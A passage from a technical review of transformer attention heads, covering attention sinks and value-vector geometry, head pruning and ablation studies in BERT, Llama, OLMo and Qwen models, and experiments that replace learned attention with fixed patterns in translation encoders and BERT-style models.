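| Factors multiplied together | First token | All later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight and relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

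For later tokens, the attention weight alone explains less than half of the variance, while weight and cosine together explain 83.4% ($R^2 = 0.834$). For the first token, the weight explains almost none of the variance. Results on the mathematics problems were very similar.

These regressions show how much information a reader loses by looking only at attention weights. A heatmap of Llama's attention omits more than half of the variation in what ordinary tokens contribute, and most of the omitted variation concerns direction. The regressions can't show that contribution weights predict what the model does, because the contribution is by definition the product of the three factors, so a regression on all three would fit perfectly.

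### Attention sinks

The first token differs from the others because it is usually an attention sink. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) report in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that sinks in language models also have much shorter value vectors than other tokens. A head with nothing to contribute can therefore put its weight on a sink with little effect on its output.

They reproduced this in a transformer with one layer and one head, trained on sequences of characters. Most characters followed fixed transition probabilities, but the character after any of three triggers was a copy of the one before the trigger. The feed-forward network learned the transition probabilities and the head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character. Everywhere else it attended to the start token, which had the shortest value vector. During training, the extra weight on the start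 token and the shrinking of its value vector reinforced each other. Replacing softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros, removed both effects.

Such a sink needs a short value vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that if a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than $(\delta+\epsilon V)/(1-\epsilon)$. For example, if the sink gets 95% of the weight, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.02, then the sink's value vector can have a length of at most about 0.07.

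Measurements in larger models agree. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, studied five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and found that the sink's value vector typically had 0.05 to 0.30 times the length of the median vector in the same head. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token gets 70.8% of the attention but accounts for only 14.2% of the contribution. (Their table has the same figures for a smaller Llama model, so one row may be a copying error.)

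The sink's vector also varies little from text to text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to the rescaling step before attention in newer models. Sink tokens reach that step with a few very large entries in nearly fixed proportions. Rescaling shrinks those entries to a moderate size and turns all such tokens into almost the same vector. A head that attends to a sink therefore adds something close to a constant.

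Some sinks are less inert. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds in image models. In the early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. In deeper layers, some sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same substantial vector to every position. The two kinds look alike on a heatmap. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, where a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

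### The cancelling role of the sink

Guo and colleagues attribute a sink's small contribution to its short value vector. Cunningham and Cirone argue that the vector's direction matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another, so they point slightly in a shared direction, while the first token's vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with them. Mudarisov and colleagues found median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2 between the sink and other tokens in all five of their models.

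Cunningham and Cirone propose that the attention sink cancels drift in a head's output. A head typically gives tiny weights to many tokens that don't matter. The component their value vectors share pushes the output in one direction, and the sink pushes it back.

The figures above allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose the sink gets 70% of the weight and has a value vector of length 0.3, while all other vectors have length 1. If 100 tokens share the remaining 30% equally, the mean of their vectors has length 0.46, so they shift the output by $0.3\times0.46=0.14$ in the shared direction. The sink shifts it back by 0.09, which cancels about two thirds of the tokens' effect. If a single token gets the whole 30% instead, it shifts the output by 0.30 in its own direction, and the sink cancels only 0.04, or 14%. The sink therefore cancels a much larger share of what thinly spread attention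 adds than of what concentrated attention adds. With a value vector of length 0.1, the sink would cancel only about 22% of the shift from the 100 tokens.

The output is then shortest when the sink gets some of the weight but not all of it. Cunningham and Cirone approximate the output's length as

$$\lVert o\rVert\approx\sqrt{\alpha^2\lVert\tilde v_1\rVert^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma+(1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

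where $\alpha$ is the sink's weight, $\kappa$ is the length of the average of the other vectors, and $\gamma$ is the dot product of that average with the sink's vector $\tilde v_1$. In the example with 100 tokens, $\kappa=0.46$ and $\gamma=-0.06$. The length falls from 0.46 with no weight on the sink to 0.19 when the sink gets 64%, then rises to 0.30 when it gets everything. The approximation fitted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B well. But a curve of this shape is weak evidence for cancelling, because a sink vector perpendicular to the others would also give a minimum below full weight, in this case at 70%.

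Cunningham and Cirone tested whether the sink's vector matters to the model by shortening it in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and measuring predictions on 128 web texts. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose steadily as the vector shrank. If the sink merely absorbed spare attention weight, shortening its vector should have done little damage, so the result suggests that the vector matters. It doesn't show that the vector matters because it opposes the others. Later layers received this nearly constant vector throughout training and may have come to rely on it for other purposes. A stronger test would keep the vector's length but rotate it so that it no longer opposed the others.

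They also showed that setting the sink's vector to zero in one head moved all the head's short outputs into the narrow range of directions where most ordinary value vectors lie. This mostly follows from the arithmetic, since the output without the sink is a weighted sum of those vectors.

Fesser and colleagues got a different result in image models. Zeroing the value vector of a sink of the first, short-vector kind hardly changed the model's final representations, but giving the sink an ordinary value vector disrupted them. The two results need not conflict, because some sinks may have vectors so short that their direction hardly matters, while the longer ones in Llama have a measurable effect. Until someone tests cancelling more widely, it is best treated as a finding about some language models.

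### How much scattered weight survives

If a scattered head gives most of its weight to a sink and spreads the rest thinly, the sink's value vector may cancel part of what the other tokens add to the head's output. A heatmap of the weights can't show this. Many analyses also rescale the weights to hide the sink, which may even make the remaining weights look like the head's main activity.

The cancelled part may not have been useful anyway. The sink's vector is nearly the same in every text, so it can only subtract something nearly constant. If two texts have different average value vectors, for instance because one contains more German words, that difference remains after the subtraction as long as the sink's weight is the same in both. Broad heads could therefore still detect properties of a whole text even if sinks cancel part of their output.

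Attention remains spread out even after accounting for value vectors. With the first token excluded, the average entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's attention weights was 2.61 nats, equivalent to about 14 equally weighted positions. Cunningham and Cirone found that multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors reduced this only to 2.58, while using the size of the contribution weights reduced it to 2.27, or about 10 positions. Some tokens with noticeable weight dropped out because their vectors were nearly perpendicular to the output, but many remained. These are averages over all heads, so scattered heads may behave differently.

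Mudarisov and colleagues classified each head by the kind of position that most often made the largest contribution. In 5.8% to 17.2% of heads, depending on the model, this was the current token. In the remaining heads, either the sink dominated or there was no privileged source, and which of these groups was larger also depended on the model. A head with no privileged source may still follow a rule about content, such as finding earlier copies of a word. But the size of this group suggests that many heads would still look irregular if heatmaps showed contributions instead of weights.

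## What happens when heads are removed

Attention weights and contribution weights describe what a head does within its layer. Researchers test whether the model depends on the head by removing it and measuring how much performance drops. Early tests on translation models and BERT found that most heads could be removed with little loss, and that heads with no identified function tended to be removed first. Tests on newer language models also find many idle heads, but their results conflict on heads with broad attention. In one experiment, removing four such heads ruined a model's ability to do arithmetic.

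### Pruning a translation encoder

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) asked whether the heads they could not interpret were redundant or did vital work that was hard to define. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each with 48 encoder heads in six layers. Their two English-Russian datasets were 2.5 million sentence pairs from the WMT translation competition and 6 million pairs of film subtitles.

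They began by ranking the heads with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the score of the word that the model prefers and shares it out backwards through the network, giving each neuron credit in proportion to what it supplied. A head's relevance is its share of the credit in its layer. In every layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest. Voita and colleagues examined the attention maps of these heads and described three functions:

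| Class | Where the head's largest weight falls |
|---|---|
| Positional | On the previous token, or on the next one, at least 90% of the time |
| Syntactic | On a grammatical partner, such as a verb's subject, at least 10% more often than a guess from the most common distance would |
| Rare-word | On the least frequent tokens in the sentence |

In the subtitle model, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the baseline guess. In the WMT model, the figures were 45% and 35%.

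The rare-word head is the most interesting of these for the study of scattered heads because it was by far the most relevant head in the first layer of every model, even though its attention was fairly spread and its rule is hard to see. In subtitles whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent, it pointed to that token 66% of the time and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time. On a heatmap, this attention produces bright columns that move from sentence to sentence, and an observer would need a list of word frequencies to recognise the rule. The most relevant heads were mostly very peaked, and every positional head had an average maximum weight above 0.8, but the rare-word head's average maximum weight was low.

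To test the remaining heads, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and trained the model to close as many gates as it could. A count of open gates changes in jumps, so it gives training no gradient to follow. They therefore made each gate random, with a learned probability of being exactly zero, and penalised the expected number of open gates:

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{h}P(g_h\neq 0)$$

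A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. Pruning started from a trained model, and the encoder continued to train while the gates closed. The decoder was frozen so that it couldn't take over the functions of the removed heads.

On the WMT data, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On the subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25. Four heads can occupy at most four of the six layers, so at least two layers of that encoder moved no information between positions at all. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered every function that Voita and colleagues had identified. With fewer heads, some functions moved, and positional heads began to track grammar as well. (Kadem and Zheng state in their review that positional heads were among the least important in this study,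 but the original results show the opposite.)

Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including those in the decoder and those connecting it to the encoder:

| Encoder heads left (of 48) | Other heads left (of 96) | BLEU of the pruned model | How much lower a model scored when trained from scratch with the same heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (no pruning) | 96 | 29.6 | – |
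| 14 | 61 | 29.62 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 46 | 29.36 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 28 | 29.06 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 21 | 28.90 | 0.49 |

Pruning removed encoder heads first, and the encoder is where Mareček and Rosa found scattered attention. But the last column shows that models with only the surviving heads from the start always translated worse than the pruned ones. Surplus heads may therefore help a model learn, even if the finished model can do without them.

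The heads that Voita and colleagues could not label probably included some scattered ones, and the order of pruning suggests that translation depended less on the unlabelled heads than on the labelled ones. But the rest of the encoder kept learning as the gates closed, so other heads and the feed-forward networks had time to compensate. The experiment therefore shows that an encoder can adapt to having 10 heads, but the other 38 may still have been contributing before they were removed.

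### Early tests on BERT

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested heads more directly in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by setting one head's output to zero and measuring the change in accuracy. Kadem and Zheng report that most of BERT's 144 heads contributed very little on the tasks tested. The heads with the largest attention weights did not always matter, and some inconspicuous heads were critical.

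This test needs a separate evaluation for every head, so Michel and colleagues also proposed a faster estimate. Let $m_h$ be a number that multiplies the output of head $h$, normally 1, and let $L(x)$ be the model's loss on text $x$. The importance of the head is

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h}\right|$$

which measures how steeply the loss responds when the head's output gets slightly weaker or stronger. The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling. If the slope is 0.3 on half the texts and −0.3 on the other half, the plain average is zero, but the importance is 0.3. The estimate is less reliable for complete removal, because a slope at $m_h=1$ need not hold all the way down to zero.

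Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) tested this score on eight GLUE tasks in *Entropy Meets Importance*. BERT-base averaged 86.80 points with all its heads, 86.42 with the least important 10% removed, 84.47 with 30% removed, and 79.50 with half removed. Removing the same proportions at random gave 85.67, 79.59 and 69.82. Since removing a random 10% of heads lowered the average by only about one point, a small loss after pruning is weak evidence that a method chose its heads well.

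Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling a single head could improve BERT's score on every one of their seven tasks. The best gain ranged from 0.1 points on sentence similarity to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, disabling a random head raised the score on average. The largest gain, 3.2 points on RTE, came from disabling all 12 heads in the first layer. On two other tasks, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

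Some of these gains may be luck. RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so a gain of 3.2 points is about nine answers, and that gain was the best among 12 layers scored on those same examples. It is harder to explain by chance why the effect goes in the same direction across tasks.

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by giving every token in a text of $L$ tokens a weight of $1/L$, so the head still passed on an average of the value vectors instead of outputting zero. This tests whether the model needs the head's learned attention weights. It can't show how important a head is if the head already attends almost uniformly, because disabling it barely changes it. Clark and colleagues found many of the BERT heads that attend most broadly in the lower layers, which may be one reason why disabling the whole first layer did so little harm.

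### Heads that work only on some texts

A head that matters little for one kind of text may matter much more for another. Guo and colleagues found an example in Llama 2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero). On Wikipedia articles, this head gave most of its weight to the first token, which acts as an attention sink and adds little to the head's output. On code from GitHub, it attended to other tokens. Setting its output to zero made predictions much worse on code but hardly affected them on Wikipedia. A pruning study that used only Wikipedia articles would have classed this head as useless.

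Guo and colleagues chose this example because its condition is easy to state. Many other heads in the model also switched between active and dormant, and some may do so under subtler conditions. A head can also switch from one token to the next. In their one-head model trained on characters, removing the head ruined predictions after the trigger characters, where the task required copying, but did not affect the others.

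*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to count inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It compared 12 ways of identifying them. Six used the average weight on the first token, the average entropy, the length of the first token's value vector, the average length of all the value vectors, the length of the head's output at the last position, and the average length of its output over all positions. The other six divided each of these measures by its average for the layer.

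For every input, they scored all the heads, set the outputs of those beyond a threshold to zero and recorded the answer. The test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They then looked for the largest share of heads that could go while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. The table gives this share for some of the models:

| Model | Heads removable by first-token weight | Heads removable by the best other score |
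|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output relative to its layer. It ranked first in eight models and among the top three in 13. Attention weights are a poorer guide because a head can attend to several ordinary-looking tokens and still produce almost nothing if their value vectors are short. The scores also picked out different heads. Except for the layer-adjusted version of first-token weight, every other score shared less than 19% of its choices with first-token weight.

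First-token weight failed most clearly in the OLMo-2 models. To label 15% of the heads in one of them as inactive on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.077, so a head that gave only about 8% of its weight to the first token counted as inactive. On a test of physical common sense, the threshold that labeled the same share was 0.265. The thresholds for output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 of the layer average on all three tests they compared. Sinks at other positions may explain part of the failure, since Guo and colleagues saw full stops act as sinks in an earlier OLMo model.

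The 12% average is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever score worked best for each model, chosen on the same exam. It also covers a different set of heads for each input. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 175 of the 1,024 heads were dispensable on a typical question, but that doesn't mean the same 175 could be removed permanently.

Scattered and broad heads are hard to classify under this scheme. The entropy score uses low entropy as a sign of inactivity, so it flags heads that attend only to a sink but also heads that attend only to the previous token, and previous-token heads were among the most important in translation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recognised that overly diffuse attention could also be a form of inactivity, but chose not to score it because heads in early layers often attend this way and early layers tend to be important. This precaution is sensible, but they did not test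 it.

The output score may still classify some broad heads as idle. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, so a broad head in a layer of peaked heads could score below half the layer average. But a head with a short output isn't necessarily idle, because later layers may be able to use a weak signal. They would have to if the head's output represented the proportion of some kind of word.

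### Pruning by entropy

Choi and colleagues take the opposite view of broad heads. They argue that the importance score of Michel and colleagues depends on a head's output and can't distinguish a head that focuses on the decisive words from one that spreads its weight. Their combined score is

$$\text{score}_h=a\,\hat I_h+(1-a)(1-\hat H_h)$$

where $\hat I_h$ is the importance and $\hat H_h$ the attention entropy, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The heads with the lowest scores go first. For example, if $a=0.7$, a head with importance 0.4 and entropy 0.9 scores 0.31, while an equally important head with entropy 0.2 scores 0.52. Of two heads with the same importance, the broader one therefore goes first. But a broad head can survive if its importance is high enough.

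| Share of BERT's heads removed | Random | Importance alone | Entropy alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.42 | 86.01 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 84.47 | 73.64 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 79.50 | 66.44 | 81.43 |

The combined score did best at every pruning level, but its advantage over importance alone was small until half the heads were removed. More than half of the 1.93-point advantage at that level came from one task, CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. On another task the two methods scored the same. Choi and colleagues also tuned $a$ separately for each task and pruning level, so they could reduce the influence of entropy wherever it hurt performance. In Llama-2-7B, the combined score improved average accuracy by up to 10.54% relative to importance alone.

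The entropy-only column would be the most direct evidence, but it is unclear which heads the method removes first. Choi and colleagues say it starts with the most concentrated heads. If so, its worse performance than random removal at 30% and 50% would show that concentrated heads matter more than average. But the method ranks heads by their entropy deficit, $1-\hat H_h$. If it removes the lowest scores first, as the combined method does, it starts with the broadest heads, and the same results would show that broad heads matter more.

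In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) also leave it unclear which heads entropy ranking removes first. Their introduction says that entropy ranking treats concentrated heads as important and keeps them. But their experiments section says that the reversed ranking removes high-entropy heads first, which implies that the ordinary ranking starts with concentrated ones. Their own method did better than entropy ranking in all four models they tested, but this can't settle which heads are expendable.

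That method, Greedy-Gnorm, contains no entropy term. For each head it measures how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in the query, key and value matrices, and multiplies the three average responses together:

$$S_h=G_Q(h)\,G_K(h)\,G_V(h)$$

Greedy-Gnorm removes the head with the lowest score, recalculates all the scores and repeats. In a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of financial news, accuracy had fallen from 96.82% to 90.08% when 27 of the 144 heads remained, judging by the published parameter counts. The entropy ranking it was compared with was calculated only once, so some of Greedy-Gnorm's advantage may come from recalculating rather than from a better measure of importance.

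The formula still treats broad and peaked heads differently. Slightly raising the score a head gives to position $j$ moves its output by about $\alpha_j(v_j-o)$. If one position has all the weight, the output $o$ equals that position's value vector and every other weight is zero, so the output does not move. The responses to the query and key matrices are then zero, and so is the product. A very peaked head could therefore be removed first, even if it reliably passes on the previous word. Greedy-Gnorm would tend to keep heads whose attention is less concentrated, while the score of Choi and colleagues favours removing them.

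### Masking four heads in Qwen3

The strongest evidence that high-entropy heads matter comes from Chen and colleagues. They masked the four heads of Qwen3-0.6B whose entropy stayed high on every task. For comparison, they also masked the three heads with consistently low entropy and four sets of other heads. GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers.

| | No masking | High entropy | Low entropy | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
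|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of the masked heads | – | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 4, 25, 28 | 4, 4, 4, 21 | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 1, 4, 21 | 2, 10, 23 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 27 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 23 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32 | 7 | 29 | 37 | 32 | 32 | 27 |
| MMLU | 50.5 | 18 | 46 | 45.5 | 47 | 46 | 50.5 |
| Questions on long stories | 13.7 | 11 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
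| Finding a fact in a long text | 81 | 69 | 80 | 83 | 72 | 74 | 84 |

The drop in mathematics is too large to be chance, so the four high-entropy heads, as a group, clearly did something the model needed. Chen and colleagues used 100 questions per task for their entropy measurements. If they did the same here, a score near 30 has a standard error of about 4.6 points. That would explain why removing set 1 seemed to improve GSM8K by 5 points, but not why removing the high-entropy set lowered it by 25.

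It is much less clear that entropy was the reason. Three of the four heads are in the first layer, and everything the model computes later builds on that layer's output. Two of the control sets, which Chen and colleagues describe as matching the high-entropy set in layers and number of heads, match only its arrangement of three heads in one layer and one in another. No control set included more than one head from the first layer. Removing Set 3, which included one of that layer's 16 heads, caused little damage in mathematics, so the model can tolerate some loss there, but removing three is a harsher test.

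Set 2 mistakenly includes one of the high-entropy heads, head 6 of layer 2, which the controls were meant to exclude. Masking it along with three others left GSM8K at 32 and lowered MATH-500 only to 24, so that head can't have caused the collapse by itself. The collapse must have come from losing the three heads in layer 1, either alone or together with this one. Consistently high entropy was therefore not enough to make a head indispensable for mathematics.

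Another reason for doubt is that the masked model scored 18% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives about 25%. A model that had only lost the ability to combine evidence should still do about as well as guessing. The lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because masking disrupted its computations more generally. It still found the right fact in a long text 69% of the time, so the disruption was not total.

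Another experiment by Chen and colleagues controls for the layer better. They trained models with 573 million parameters in which two heads of one layer ran a second time on the updated vectors, and compared repeating the two highest-entropy heads with repeating the two lowest-entropy heads in the same layer. Perplexity was 23.97 without any repetition. In layer 2, it fell to 23.45 with the high-entropy heads and 23.50 with the low-entropy ones. The corresponding figures were 23.49 and 23.51 in layer 8, and 23.50 and 23.80 in layer 16. Repeating the high-entropy heads gave lower perplexity in all three layers, but only the gap in layer 16 is sizeable, and Chen and colleagues trained each version only once. The experiment also tests which heads benefit from extra computation, which doesn't establish which heads would hurt performance most if removed.

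The main version of this method excludes layer 1 because, in those models, all of the layer's heads stayed close to maximum entropy and did not develop distinct roles. If Qwen3 is similar, the masking experiment may have measured the importance of layer 1 as a whole, not of the three high-entropy heads. A fairer test would also mask other sets of three heads in that layer. The remaining 13 heads allow 286 such sets, enough to show whether the three high-entropy heads are unusual.

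Chen and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Choi and colleagues to the choice of task, saying that the pruning study tested only simple sentiment classification. That study actually covered eight language-understanding tasks in BERT and several kinds of question in Llama-2. Task may still matter, because masking the four Qwen3 heads hurt performance on mathematics far more than on finding facts. But the two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the combined pruning score would keep a broad head if removing it would greatly raise the loss, and the three heads in layer 1 may well be such heads.

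The first layer's importance also varies between models. When Choi and colleagues pruned BERT for CoLA by importance alone, they removed mostly lower-layer heads. Adding entropy to the pruning criterion spread the removals across all layers, even though BERT's broadest heads are mainly in the lower ones. A rule about broad heads learned from one small language model therefore shouldn't be applied to all models.

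### What ablation cannot show

Ablation can miss a head's function when another head provides the same information. Suppose two heads each add a signal of strength 1.5 for "the subject is plural", and a later neuron responds when the total is at least 1. The neuron still responds after either head is removed, so each head appears useless when tested alone, but it stops responding when both are removed. Kadem and Zheng point out that tests of importance often assume that the effect of removing one component doesn't depend on the others. This assumption often fails in transformers, because later components can compensate for the one removed. Testing pairs of heads would reveal some of this backup, but BERT-base has 10,296 pairs, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776.

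When Guo and Sheridan removed a single head from BERT, the gradients of the query matrices changed in other layers as well as in the head's own. So the importance of the remaining heads depends on which ones have already been removed. A head that looks expendable in the intact model may become essential once its backup is missing, which could be one reason accuracy often falls suddenly after a long stretch of harmless pruning.

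Zero ablation can also make a head look more important than it is, because the zeros can disrupt later layers, as Li and Janson found in GPT-2. Broad heads may be especially prone to this error, since much of their output may be a component that the value vectors share in every text, and later layers can come to rely on it.

Mean ablation would preserve the constant part of a head's output. If Qwen3 kept its mathematics scores when the outputs of the four heads were fixed at their averages, the scores would depend on that constant part and not on what the heads gathered from each question. If the scores still collapsed, there would be a much stronger case that the heads help combine information. Zero ablation is less of a problem for the inactive heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues identified by the length of their output vectors, because those vectors are already short.

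A successful removal shows only that the model could do without the head on a particular test, within a chosen tolerance. Suppose a head is essential for one question in 200 and irrelevant to the rest. Removing it lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so a study that accepts small losses could easily count the removal as harmless, even though the head has a definite function.

This gap is particularly wide for scattered heads, because nobody knows in advance which texts would bring out their function. None of these studies chose heads for having irregular attention. The contrast Guo and colleagues found between code and encyclopedia articles suggests a way to look for texts that bring out a head's function. Researchers could remove one scattered head, measure the change in loss on many kinds of text, and examine the passages where the loss rises most. If those passages share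 a feature, such as a rare construction or a particular file format, that would be a better clue to the head's rule than its heatmap on ten ordinary sentences.

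## What happens when learned attention is replaced by a fixed pattern

Removing a head deletes both its choice of positions and its average of their value vectors, so the test can't show which one the model needed. Freezing a head's attention weights separates them. The frozen head still averages the value vectors of the current text, but it uses the same weights $c_{ij}$ for every text:

$$\tilde o_i=\sum_{j}c_{ij}\,v_j$$

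If the model performs as well with the fixed pattern as it did before, it didn't need the head's attention to depend on the text. The head may still do useful averaging, but the model didn't rely on any information its weights carry about a particular sentence. Mean ablation is a harsher test because it fixes the head's whole output, which also discards the current value vectors.

Freezing a head's attention at its average pattern barely changes a head that always attends to the previous token, but it changes a scattered head a lot. Averaged over many 40-token sentences, the invented one-word head gives each position a weight of about 1/40, so freezing it makes it attend roughly equally to every position.

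### Positional patterns in translation encoders

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained translation models in which seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer had fixed weights from the start. Three heads attended only to the current, previous and next token, respectively. Two covered the more distant text, one on the left and one on the right. The other two covered the whole sentence, one with most weight near its end and one with most weight near its start. The head for the more distant left context spreads its attention broadly but follows a simple rule, with weights that grow with the cube of the position. At the 21st token, the nearest eligible token gets 19% of the weight and earlier ones get gradually less.

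| Training sentences | Direction | BLEU, eight learned heads | BLEU, seven fixed and one learned | BLEU, one learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 million | English–German | 26.75 | 26.52 | 26.26 |
| 11.5 million | German–English | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |
| 2.9 million | English–German | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
| 2.9 million | German–English | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
| 159,000 | German–English | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
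| 133,000 | English–Vietnamese | 29.85 | 31.05 | 28.67 |
| 133,000 | Vietnamese–English | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
| 90,000 | Korean–English | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 |

Fixing the heads' attention patterns lowered BLEU by 0.2 to 0.6 when models had millions of training sentences. With small datasets it raised BLEU by 1.2 to 3.0, probably because the models no longer had to learn simple positional patterns from little data. The fixed heads did contribute, since models with only the learned head scored lower in every case.

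Raganato and colleagues also disabled one head at a time, in all encoder layers, after training on the 2.9 million sentences. Disabling the previous-token head lowered BLEU by about 3 points in both translation directions. Disabling the broad left-context head lowered it by 1.42 into German and 2.85 into English, while disabling the learned head lowered it by only 0.58 and 0.78. A broad head whose weights don't depend on the words can therefore matter more than a learned one.

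Models that were instead trained with the eighth head also fixed scored 24.64 and 30.56, almost the same as with one learned head. So removing a learned head hurts a model that has come to rely on it, even though a model trained without one performs about as well.

BLEU scores do not fully reflect the loss in translation quality. On a test of whether the model prefers the right translation of an ambiguous German word, disabling the learned head lowered accuracy from 0.834 to 0.816. With a decoder of one layer instead of six, accuracy fell from 0.793 to 0.761. The words that resolve an ambiguity can appear anywhere in the sentence, so a positional rule is poorly suited to finding them.

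### Gaussian self-attention and the exception of cross-attention

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) fixed all the self-attention in the encoder and decoder. Each head's weights followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one token, centred on the current token or one of its neighbours. The central token got a weight of 0.40, the tokens beside it 0.24 each, and those two away 0.05 each. Across eight combinations of dataset and translation direction, the change in BLEU ranged from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 1.2.

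On English–Romanian, the model scored 33.0 BLEU with learned self-attention, 32.9 with the fixed curves and 27.0 with no self-attention. Nearly all of the BLEU gain from self-attention therefore came from mixing neighbouring vectors, not from learning which positions to mix.

Other parts of the model probably compensated for the fixed weights. When You and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks from four-layer models and trained them, the model with learned self-attention lost 1.8 BLEU and the one with fixed self-attention lost 3.2, so the fixed-attention model evidently depended more on those networks. It also fell further behind the learned model on subject-verb agreement as the distance between subject and verb grew.

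Cross-attention, which gives the decoder access to the source sentence, was much harder to replace. For each target position, You and colleagues centred the curve near the corresponding source position, adjusting for the average difference in sentence length. With both kinds of attention fixed, BLEU fell by 4.7 to 10.3 points. Using a single learned cross-attention head in the last decoder layer, with no cross-attention elsewhere, reduced the drop to between 1.1 and 3.3 points.

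Word order is a likely explanation, because the decoder has to find the source words relevant to its next word, and their positions vary from sentence to sentence. The models lost about half their BLEU between English and Japanese, which order words very differently, but only 12% from English to French. These datasets also differ greatly in size, so word order may not explain the whole gap.

Encoder self-attention, where Mareček and Rosa found their scattered heads, thus proved easy to replace with fixed patterns, so an encoder can evidently support good translation without scattered heads. As with pruning, this doesn't establish that the scattered heads in a normally trained encoder do nothing.

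### Constant matrices in BERT and its successors

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, avoided retraining the language model. Their method, PAPA, runs a trained model on a set of unlabelled texts $D$ and averages each head's weights position by position:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\alpha_{ij}(x)$$

The average leaves out padding tokens. Hassid and colleagues also put SEP in fixed places, at the end of the input and, for pairs of sentences, also in the middle, because a constant matrix can't follow a token that moves. They then replaced the learned weights with these averages and trained a small classifier on the vectors from all the layers, without changing the language model.

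The tests covered the base and large versions of BERT and two later encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on six English tasks. Four tasks involve classifying sentences or sentence pairs, one involves finding names of people, places and organisations, and one involves labelling parts of speech. When every attention matrix was held constant, the models performed 8% worse on average than the same models with learned weights.

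To choose which heads to replace, Hassid and colleagues first gave each head a mixture of its learned and constant weights, $\lambda\alpha_{ij}+(1-\lambda)c_{ij}$, and learned $\lambda$ together with the classifier. They then made the heads with the smallest $\lambda$ use only the constant weights. Replacing half the heads this way lowered performance little or not at all in almost all cases, and some scores improved slightly.

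The models that performed best with learned attention lost the most performance when all their attention matrices were made constant. Hassid and colleagues suggest that better models make more use of input-dependent attention. The trend is clear, but it comes from six models in three families.

For RoBERTa-base they also report what happens when every head outputs zero, which allows a direct comparison of freezing and removal:

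| Task | Learned weights | Constant average weights | All heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between two sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
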